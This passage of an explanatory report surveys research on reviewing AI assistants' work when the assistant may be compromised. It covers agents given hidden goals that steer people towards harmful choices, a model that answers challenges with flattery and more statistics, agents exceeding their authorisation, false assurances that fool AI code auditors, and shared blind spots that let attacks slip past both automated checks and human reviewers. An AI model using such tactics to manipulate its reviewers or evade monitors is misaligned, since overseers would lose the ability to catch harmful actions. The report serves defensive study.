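Anthropic has an interest in the result, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default. But it also offers some evidence from real user sessions. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different work.

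Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests to click "OK" will not produce safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops prompt injections. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when a change affects important production systems. Given the 13.6%, that advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough, and different enough from routine prompts, that people actually read what they are reviewing.

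### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

Approval prompts show a person one command at a time. Someone watching an agent work can see more, but may still look at very little of it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this using dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate people's choices, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two participants, who didn't know the study was about manipulation, did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight.

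In a simplified version of supervision, participants watched a recording of Operator at work, with its plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the video, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task.

Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they supervised. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no difference in four and a worse result in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's decision could change a result by nine percentage points.

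Much of this success was due to Operator. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it had avoided the manipulation in 11 of the tasks and paused to ask for confirmation in the other five. Supervised runs avoided the manipulation 98% of the time in those 11 tasks, but averaged 54% in the five where a person had to decide. That was better than the 33% that people managed alone on the same five tasks, but supervisors still accepted nearly half of the manipulative designs at the points where Operator had previously stopped to ask.

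Supervisors also noticed fewer dark patterns, reporting no awareness of one in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people followed the agent's path and overlooked the rest of the page. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent chose, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. One of the four accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then went back to the website and decided the bags were probably too small.

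The display added to the difficulty. Eight participants described switching between the panels and often missing actions as they did, and 13 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Interpreting the agent left them less effort for examining the page.

People could notice less and still avoid more because they often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without having identified any manipulation. In signal detection terms, they had become more willing to object but no better at recognising what was wrong. Every website in the study contained a dark pattern, so no objection could count as a false alarm. On the ordinary web, where many pages are harmless, the same habit would interrupt many legitimate tasks, and people who grew tired of the interruptions might well stop objecting.

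## False reassurance through explanations and conversation

A maintainer who questions a recommendation will usually look first at the assistant's reasons. Suppose the assistant recommends approving a code change because it only renames a function, follows the library's usual pattern and passes every test. The maintainer could read the code to see whether it is harmless, or just check whether the explanation makes sense. Checking the explanation takes a few seconds, but an explanation that makes sense can still be false.

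The assistant's reasons therefore give attackers a separate way to influence the reviewer. An attacker who can't alter the recommendation or the code may still be able to alter the reasons that appear beside them. Conversation adds more opportunities, because each question the reviewer asks is answered by the same source. Automation bias can occur without any argument, but a reviewer who has read an argument and found it sound may also feel that they have done the checking.

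### Wrong answers with convincing explanations

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 40 multiple-choice exam questions to each of 205 people, recruited from a US university and the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Every question came with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, while 30 were wrong and had explanations that a language model wrote to persuade. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said whether they had relied mainly on the explanation, their own knowledge or their general view of AI.

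The researchers measure the effect with what they call the trust miscalibration gap. For a question $q$ and a persuasive strategy $s$, it is

$$\Delta T(q,s) = \mathbb{E}_u[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))] - \mathbb{E}_u[T(u,q,e_B(q))].$$

Here $T$ is the trust that person $u$ reports, $e_A$ is the persuasive explanation of the wrong answer, $e_B$ is the ordinary explanation of the right one, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over people. The gap is large and negative when people can tell right answers from wrong ones, zero when they trust both equally, and positive when they trust the wrong answer more.

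Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, their trust was 1.29 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Across all answers it was about 0.37 points lower, so participants did distinguish right from wrong to some extent. The small difference among those who relied on the explanation may also exaggerate the effect of explanations. Participants who recognised a wrong answer would probably have said they relied on their own knowledge, leaving mostly people who hadn't recognised it in the explanation group.

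The gap varied widely with the kind of question.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
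| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

On hard questions, participants trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. Reviewers will probably want an assistant's help most with hard items.

People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (a gap of −0.14), and those without a bachelor's degree did little better (−0.19 to −0.26). Graduates had gaps of −0.5 to −0.6. The two weaker groups probably overlapped a lot, since some participants came from a university. People with strong initial trust in AI told right answers from wrong ones better than most by the paper's own measure, with trust of 5.78 in right answers and 4.61 in wrong ones. Fan and colleagues still count them among the most vulnerable, because their trust in wrong answers stayed comparatively high.

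Trust stayed highest when explanations read like sober expert writing, and was generally lower when they were flattering or emotional. A measured tone is therefore not evidence that an explanation is honest.

The study mainly measures what people reported. Participants rated their trust but didn't have to act on any answer, and their average rating of 4.5 is only just above the middle of the scale. No participant saw a wrong answer without an explanation, so the results can't show how much trust the explanations added.

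### Altered explanations and real choices

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that measured people's decisions. Crowdworkers judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI gave them a recommendation and an explanation, which scored how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the recommendation. The researchers altered these scores for some participants but did not change the recommendations.

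In one version, they chose the alterations to turn people against a group, such as women in the income task or black defendants in the reoffending task. Decisions became significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks, and the evidence was weaker in the toxicity task. In another version, they chose alterations to help people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Accuracy rose significantly in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

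Participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the genuine ones, whichever way the alterations pushed their decisions. Such ratings are only an indirect test of whether people noticed anything odd. The helpful alterations improved decisions even though the explanations did not accurately describe how the AI had reached its recommendation, so an organisation whose reviewers do better with explanations can't conclude that the explanations are true.

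### Advisers that are always wrong

Reviewers might learn over time which assistants deserve their trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser by text message. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, a helpful adviser was always right, a mixed one was right half the time, and an unhelpful one was always wrong. In the fifth, the adviser disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

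In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the last question, which they had been unsure about, the helpful adviser persuaded 95% of them, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students received no such feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce the adviser's influence.

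In the third experiment, 420 students received randomly assigned feedback. The last question was now the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, which made its task much harder. Some participants had a conversation, while others saw only a one-line hint. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

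| Adviser's earlier record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to how persuasive it was. The unhelpful adviser's 48% was higher than the helpful one's 38%, but each conversation group had only about 50 people, so the difference could be chance.

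When people received feedback on an adviser's answers, those who had seen it proved wrong four times mostly ignored it, while those who had seen it proved right four times were the most likely to abandon a correct answer when it misled them. A maintainer whose assistant has worked well for months is in the second group's position when an attacker compromises it. Feedback on past reports helps the maintainer recognise an assistant that keeps making mistakes, but it can also make them more likely to believe the first bad report after a long run of good ones.

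Reviewers rarely get even the useful kind of feedback. A maintainer may learn that a change was harmful only if it breaks something, and an editor may never learn that a paper was unsound. The attacker also has good reason to keep them from finding out. Unless the organisation places known problems in the review queue, a reviewer working with a compromised assistant is in a position most like that of the participants who received no feedback.

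Catching an occasional error doesn't seem to be enough to make people trust an adviser less. In the third experiment, during the first four conversations without feedback, the adviser won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Participants resisted many false claims, but in the final conversation they gave an adviser that had made only false claims as much credit as one that had made no false claims. Similarly, a maintainer who corrects one bad report may keep trusting the assistant that produced it.

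Participants in the first experiment also rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% took its final advice. People can therefore follow advice from a source they say they distrust, which is a reason for caution about the trust ratings that Fan and colleagues collected. Participants could not tell error from malice either, and thought it about equally likely that the unhelpful adviser had made mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). A reviewer needs to know which it is, because sabotage would mean rechecking everything the assistant has reported rather than correcting one mistake.

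The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. The researchers recruited 263 adults online as decision-makers, all of whom received feedback. Their final answer matched the adviser's in 83% of conversations with an AI and 65% of those with a person. In first conversations where the decision-maker and adviser disagreed, the figures were 83% and 50%, so the AI had an advantage before it had any track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers tends to start high and then be lost, rather than build up slowly.

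Conversation did give the truth some advantage. The researchers pooled the experiments and estimated that participants with 90% confidence in their answer were about 17 percentage points easier to persuade of a truth than of a falsehood. At 50% confidence the advantage almost disappeared, and in the third experiment one-line hints gave the truth no advantage. Questioning an assistant can therefore expose a false claim, but mainly when the reviewer already knows the subject well.

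### Assistants with a hidden aim

Those advisers argued openly for an answer. A compromised assistant might instead appear to help the reviewer choose while favouring one option. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 233 participants. Each person considered either three imaginary purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or three imaginary emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

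One agent was neutral, another had a secret goal of steering the person towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of established psychological tactics. In the emotional situations, people moved to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral agent, 42.3% with the secret goal alone and 41.5% with the added tactics. In the financial situations, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent. The paper gives two figures for the neutral agent in the financial situations, 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results section, but both are well below 60%.

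The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people chose badly, so an attacker who can change an assistant's goal may not need to know any psychology. Participants could also read descriptions of all four options before they talked to the agent, much as a recruiter can read the applications, but this access did not prevent the harm.

Few participants noticed the manipulation. Between 76% and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative agent found it helpful. The researchers didn't ask about hidden motives, but some participants mentioned signs of them anyway. In the financial situations, 13% and 29% of those who talked to the two manipulative agents did so, compared with 8% and 10% in the emotional situations. More might have done so if asked directly. The choices were also hypothetical, and people spending their own money might have compared the options more carefully.

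### When professionals argue back

A sceptical reviewer who challenges the assistant may only prompt it to argue harder for its original answer. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who challenged OpenAI's GPT-4 while using it to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers analysed all 4,339 of their prompts. When consultants questioned an answer, the model tended to defend it with more statistics. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, then a wider mix of arguments, while keeping its original conclusion.

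Nobody had told the model to mislead the consultants. The pattern matters if an assistant is compromised, because a reviewer who asks it to justify itself gets more material from the source in doubt. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that the amount of unrequested data could lead users to override their own expert judgement. Recchia and colleagues had also found that questioning a model made people more confident in its answers, even when the answers were wrong.

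The evidence is weaker than the warnings suggest. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants gave up a correct view, so the study, as he describes it, is mainly about the model's replies. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244, perhaps because only 72 of them tried to validate the output. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it had none, the model wasn't necessarily misleading anyone by defending its recommendation. Later models may concede more readily or argue better.

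Walsh passes on the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat. For a code reviewer, that means opening the file or running the code. This advice is sound even if the study's other conclusions are not, because an outside check doesn't depend on how persuasive the assistant is.

### From students to expert reviewers

The consultants were professionals, but most of the other evidence comes from students and crowdworkers. Jones and colleagues drew their first three samples from psychology students with an average age of about 21, and only seven participants in Fan and colleagues' study had a doctorate or professional degree. Expert reviewers could be harder to mislead than these participants.

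The most important difference is that experts know more. Participants in Fan and colleagues' study trusted right answers much more than wrong ones when they relied on what they knew. Those in Jones and colleagues' study resisted falsehoods better when they were confidently right. Experts can also consult the original material and other sources, which Jones and colleagues told their participants not to do. Experts also have a reputation to protect, whereas those students earned nothing extra for being right.

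These advantages shrink where reviewers most need help. A statistician who reviews a paper on genetics may know the statistics well but depend on the assistant for the genetics. Confidence is a poor guide to where a person's knowledge ends. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first but were no better at resisting the adviser. This is a weak test of expertise because it relies on self-ratings, only 3% of which were "advanced". Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking more were modestly better at resisting.

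Reviewers are also at a disadvantage compared with these students, because they often read the assistant's report before forming any view, while the students committed to an answer before the adviser spoke. The students were easiest to persuade when they were unsure, and a reviewer who hasn't yet opened the file has little basis for a confident view.

The direction of these findings probably carries over to experts, especially outside their own specialty, but the percentages don't. A figure such as 48% comes from young people arguing about puzzles with nothing at stake, so it can't be used to estimate how often a compromised assistant would deceive an experienced editor.

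### Labels that expose manipulation

One possible remedy is to point out manipulation as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface called DISARM and tested it on 488 people recruited online. Each participant asked an AI agent for advice, and the agent had a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging them towards risky financial decisions. After the agent's third reply, 238 of them saw a warning that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the phrase that applied the pressure, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve. A summary showed a count of the tactics over the whole conversation.

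The researchers measured, on a 100-point scale, how far people's beliefs moved towards the agent's goal. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.3 points without the labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. People who saw the labels also thought the advice was more biased and the agent was less ethical and less reliable. Their trust in its good intentions averaged 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

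Confidence in the belief rose by about 11 points after a conversation with a manipulative agent, whether or not people saw the labels. With the labels, willingness to act on the agent's advice fell, but by less than opinions of its ethics and intentions did. People who saw the labels offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages. They questioned the agent's motives in fewer than 5%, much less often than they argued about the content of its advice.

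The main obstacle to using such labels in practice is that the interface took them from the agent's own plan, in which it chose each tactic before writing its reply. A compromised assistant wouldn't honestly disclose its tactics to its reviewer, so a real interface would have to infer them from the text. Smith and colleagues tried this on 100 replies and found it unreliable. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately about which tactics the replies contained, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs.

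The experiment also had no group that saw only the opening warning, so the detailed labels may have contributed less than the statement that the agent could be manipulative. Every agent in the experiment was manipulative, so any increase in suspicion counted as an improvement. A reviewer who saw the same labels on an honest assistant's reports might reject sound advice. Smith and colleagues have shown that people discount an assistant when a reliable source tells them it is manipulating them, but measuring whether labels help people tell honest assistants from compromised ones would require a test with both.

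## When the assistant and the person miss the same items

A harmful code change gets through a review when the assistant doesn't flag it and the maintainer then doesn't notice it. If the assistant misses 10% of harmful changes and the maintainer misses 20%, the share that gets past both is 2% only if the maintainer finds the changes the assistant missed as easily as all the others. There are several reasons to doubt this, so an organisation that multiplies the two average miss rates may underestimate how many harmful changes get through.

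### How to calculate what both will miss

The formula that always holds is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{assistant misses}) \times P(\text{person misses} \mid \text{assistant missed}).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The last term is the person's miss rate on items the assistant has already missed. It can be much higher than the person's average miss rate. Any flagged changes that the maintainer approves anyway add to this.

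Two checkers have dependent errors when they fail on the same items more often than chance would produce. This can happen even if they work separately. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 harmful changes are plain and 100 are well disguised, and that the assistant and the maintainer each miss 5% of the plain ones and 60% of the disguised ones. Each misses 105 changes, or 10.5%. Multiplying their overall miss rates gives an estimate of 11 changes that get past both. The actual total is about 38, made up of 2 plain changes and 36 disguised ones, which is more than three times the estimate.

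More generally, let $m_A(x)$ and $m_P(x)$ be the chances that the assistant and the person miss item $x$ when each judges it separately. Averaged over all harmful items,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \bar m_A\,\bar m_P + \operatorname{Cov}(m_A, m_P).$$

The covariance is positive when the same items tend to be hard for both checkers, and negative when one tends to succeed where the other fails. In the example, it adds 2.7 percentage points to the predicted 1.1%.

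### The 1,053 commands, counted together

This overlap can be measured in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, because auto mode judged the same dangerous commands they did. Anthropic published enough counts to fill in the whole table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

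Testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5.2%). Auto mode missed 11.0% of all the commands, and testers missed 94.8% of those, so both missed 10.4%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 9.5%.

The gap is less than one percentage point mainly because the testers caught so little. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have added about 16 commands to those auto mode caught. They added 6, so dependence eliminated more than half of what they would have contributed.

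Six is a small count, so the testers' true catch rate on commands that auto mode misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Even the top of that range is below 14.6%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If a few commands recurred across many sessions, the 116 misses would include fewer distinct commands, and the estimate would be less certain.

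The testers and auto mode had no access to each other's verdicts, so neither could have deferred to the other. They most likely missed some of the same commands because those were harder for both to recognise as dangerous. In a live review, where people know that an automated check has already passed a command, they could defer to it and miss even more of the same commands.

### Hard items, deference and deliberate selection

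Shared difficulty is the mildest cause of dependent errors, because nobody has to be careless or hostile. A disguised change is hard for any reader to spot, so training the maintainer or buying a better assistant may lower both miss rates and still leave the same few changes undetected.

Deference to the assistant makes shared misses more common by changing how the person works. In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, students with an automated aid missed far more of the events that the aid failed to announce than students who faced the same events without an aid. The aid's failure to announce these events caused most of the misses it shared with the students.

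An attacker can create dependence between the checkers' errors by choosing which items to submit. If everything the attacker submits is as well disguised as the 100 hard changes in the example, 36% of it gets past both checkers, rather than the overall average of 3.8%. An attacker who has also compromised the assistant can suppress its warnings on the items that the maintainer is least able to judge. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on AI agents fail together and warns that a good result on ordinary items offers no protection against attacks aimed at the items that every check misses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly recommends measuring the errors that panels of AI evaluators share on outputs that a system optimised to score well can produce, instead of assuming that evaluators from different companies err independently.

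Past performance is therefore most informative about items that the assistant and the person both miss because they are hard for both. It is somewhat informative about misses caused by the person deferring to the assistant, if the reviewers were working in their usual way. It provides very little evidence about misses on items that an attacker deliberately selected.

### Whether manipulation wears out trust

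Frequent manipulation may partly reduce its own effect. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025), an earlier paper by the researchers who tested persuasive explanations, argues that people's trust in an AI follows its performance, so each manipulated output that turns out to be wrong lowers that trust. Once people stop relying on the AI, manipulating its output no longer affects their decisions. In the formula, the attack raises the assistant's miss rate but eventually lowers the person's miss rate by making the person more watchful.

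They put this into a simulation in which a person's reliance on the AI is a running average of past and recent experience,

$$r^*_{i+1} = \alpha\, r^*_i + (1-\alpha)\, r_{i+1}.$$

Here $r_{i+1}$ is the newest assessment, $r^*_i$ is the reliance carried over from earlier tasks, and $\alpha$ sets how slowly old experience fades. The person follows the AI while reliance is above a threshold and decides alone when it falls below. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time and the person 90%. Over ten tasks, the most harmful plan contained only two manipulations. More manipulations did no additional harm and sometimes reduced it. Two manipulations spaced apart did more harm than two in a row because good output in between restored the person's trust.

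The simulation had no human participants, and the researchers chose how quickly trust would fall and recover. Their most important assumption is that a manipulated output leaves the person with a bad experience. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who received no feedback were about as easy to persuade after four wrong answers as after four right ones. A maintainer who approves a hidden flaw may not learn of it for months, and until then has no reason to trust the assistant less.

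The simulation also scored attacks by their average damage over all ten tasks, but an attacker who wants a single harmful change accepted doesn't need lasting influence. In the earlier queue of 1,000 code changes, the assistant already misclassified 100, so one more wrong report would not noticeably alter its record. Rare manipulation can therefore leave the person's trust in the assistant and deference to it unchanged.

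An attacker may also aim to erode trust. Fan and colleagues point out that people who have lost confidence in an AI may keep overriding it when it is right. A maintainer who abandons a mostly sound assistant after a burst of obvious errors has to review the whole queue unaided.

### Whether a second AI checker helps

Unlike another person, a second AI doesn't get tired, but how much it adds to the assistant depends on whether it fails on different items. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated samples from one model make nearly the same errors, so running the same model again is close to useless. Different models did better but still shared many errors.

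Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a varied panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. For each pair, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\varphi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

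$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}.$$

On the main dataset the average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. An editor who sees nine favourable AI verdicts therefore has much less evidence than nine independent verdicts would provide.

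Mixing vendors barely helped, because models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than models from different companies. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat lower correlation of 0.21 among ten models with downloadable weights, so the ten together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

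Sentence pairs are a loose stand-in for code or manuscripts. The models in Kohli's panel are now old, and some of their "errors" were disagreements with the majority answer on items where people were divided. Yang's study is closer to real reviewing. It used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a good check should block. Every action was assessed by four AI judges and by one set of fixed rules that match patterns in the text of a command.

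| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The rules were the less accurate check on their own but the more useful partner. Yang expresses such results as the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate,

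$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. When an escalation to a human counts as a miss, any two AI judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules and one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

A checker can also miss fewer items without improving the overall review. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell by a fifth, but the added rules caught nothing that a panel of three AI judges had missed. A team that compared only individual miss rates would have considered the upgrade a success.

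However, fixed rules are not a general solution, because they missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked in a set outside the area they were written for. Seven joint misses are too few to prove independence, and Yang's formal test for it failed. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks, and anyone who knows a fixed rule can avoid matching it.

The two studies disagree about how much shared difficulty matters. Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main dataset to shared difficulty, or 13.5% with a finer measure. Yang's estimates for pairs of AI judges range from 32% to 62%. Part of the gap may come from how they define a hard item. Kohli uses disagreement among people, while Yang uses the number of other automated checks that failed. Items that confuse several models may be clear to a person, in which case a human reviewer could catch errors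 that another model would miss.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that even a different model needs an outside reference, such as a written statement of what the code should do. Without one, it can only compare code with code and can't tell whether the change does what the maintainer wanted. The paper doesn't measure this, but its argument fits a well-written change that does the wrong thing.

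### AI checkers that accept another tool's assurances

Those measurements come from checkers that worked separately. When an organisation chains them, the second AI reads the first tool's report and can defer to it much as a person would. *Trusting the Tool*, a study from October 2026, tested this with 916 vulnerable functions, each paired with its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors judged whether the code was safe, using notes presented as the output of a program-analysis tool. The researchers made some of the notes false, reporting either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing one was missing (a false alarm).

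False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the vulnerabilities with true notes and 64% with false assurances. It became more accurate with false alarms, apparently because they led it to look for the safety check and find it. Its answers disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

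Inability to spot the false assurances explains little of this. When the researchers asked the same model to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, but in the ordinary audits it mostly hadn't checked. Omission errors in people follow a similar pattern, since people start searching when warned and stop when reassured. A false assurance is also more useful than a false alarm to an attacker who wants code approved.

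Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims that still needed verifying raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions used to develop the idea, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, which could be chance. The model did better when it verified each claim in a separate step and was then shown which claims had failed. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, detection rose from 78% to 84%, which again could be chance.

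Neither kind of false note affected one model, which labelled nearly everything vulnerable and would therefore be of little use to a maintainer. The study also covered only single functions, and a reader could refute every false assurance from the code shown. Real errors in a tool's guarantees may be harder to refute, so the true effect could be larger.

### Tests of an automated approval check

Many developers now rely on auto mode, so its miss rate matters beyond Anthropic's study of testers. Miss rates in published tests range from 0% to 81%.

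Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. These are the company's own early figures, and with only 52 actions, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

Two outside companies later tested auto mode for Anthropic, which published the results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. That figure includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic beforehand, but the check also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The stronger version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, though it missed about 2% of those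 the earlier version had caught.

Trajectory Labs tested indirect prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But fewer than one in a thousand attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded even without auto mode, so this result is mainly evidence about the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a better example of what a check can add, since attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's own automated review.

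The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and zero successes in one set of scenarios does not guarantee zero in others. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that an outside researcher succeeded against auto mode in three of five runs that August.

The least favourable figures come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich. It introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 routine requests, many of them vague, such as asking an agent to cancel an old computing job when similar jobs belong to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142, or 81.0%.

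Auto mode didn't check some of these actions because it doesn't examine edits to files inside the user's project, on the grounds that developers can review and undo them later. Of the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. The share of tasks the agent completed safely rose only from 29.7% without auto mode to 32.8% with it.

| Test | What the check faced | Unsafe items that got through |
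|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early test | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 unauthorised actions, mostly close to authorised ones | 81.0% overall, 70.3% of those examined |
| Anthropic, study of testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research | Artificial attacks in real coding sessions | 12%, then 7% |
| Trajectory Labs | 720 injection attempts against the agent and the check together | 0% |

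Most of the difference comes from the items. In the study of testers, the text of the command showed that it was dangerous. In AmPermBench, a command that cancelled the right job looked almost identical to one that cancelled the wrong job. Anthropic had found a related weakness in its own test, where the check usually identified an action as risky but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. AmPermBench consists largely of such cases, so Ji and colleagues do not think their 81.0% contradicts Anthropic's 17%.

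The tests also counted different events. The Trajectory Labs figure is the share of injection attempts in which the agent acted on the planted text and the check then let the action through, so it measures how often both safeguards failed. The AmPermBench figure counts only actions the agent had already attempted. The versions differed too, since Ji and colleagues ran their test in April 2026, before Anthropic announced its improvements.

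AmPermBench is limited because it used one model in simulated workplaces, and 78 of the 115 misses came from a single kind of task, deleting old stored files. An AI model also decided which actions were unsafe, though a person who rechecked 50 of them agreed on 44.

We don't know how often a person reviewing alongside auto mode would catch the actions it wrongly allows. In the study of testers, the rate was 5.2%, but those testers were judging commands in a workspace that wasn't theirs. Someone who has asked an agent to cancel a job knows which job they meant, while auto mode has to infer it from their words. A user who read the request might therefore catch many of the actions that auto mode missed in AmPermBench, and their errors might overlap less with auto mode's than the testers' did among the 1,053 commands. Ji and colleagues had no human reviewers, so their results don't show whether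 this is true.

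## Designing a review that survives a compromised assistant

An organisation can't rule out that someone will manipulate its reviewing assistant, so it needs a review that still works when that happens. At a minimum, one manipulated assistant must not determine both what the reviewer sees and what the reviewer concludes. A maintainer needs another way to find a harmful code change that the assistant hides, and independent grounds for rejecting one that it recommends approving. Most measures that meet this requirement add reading time, so an organisation has to choose where to use them.

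### Before the reviewer forms a view

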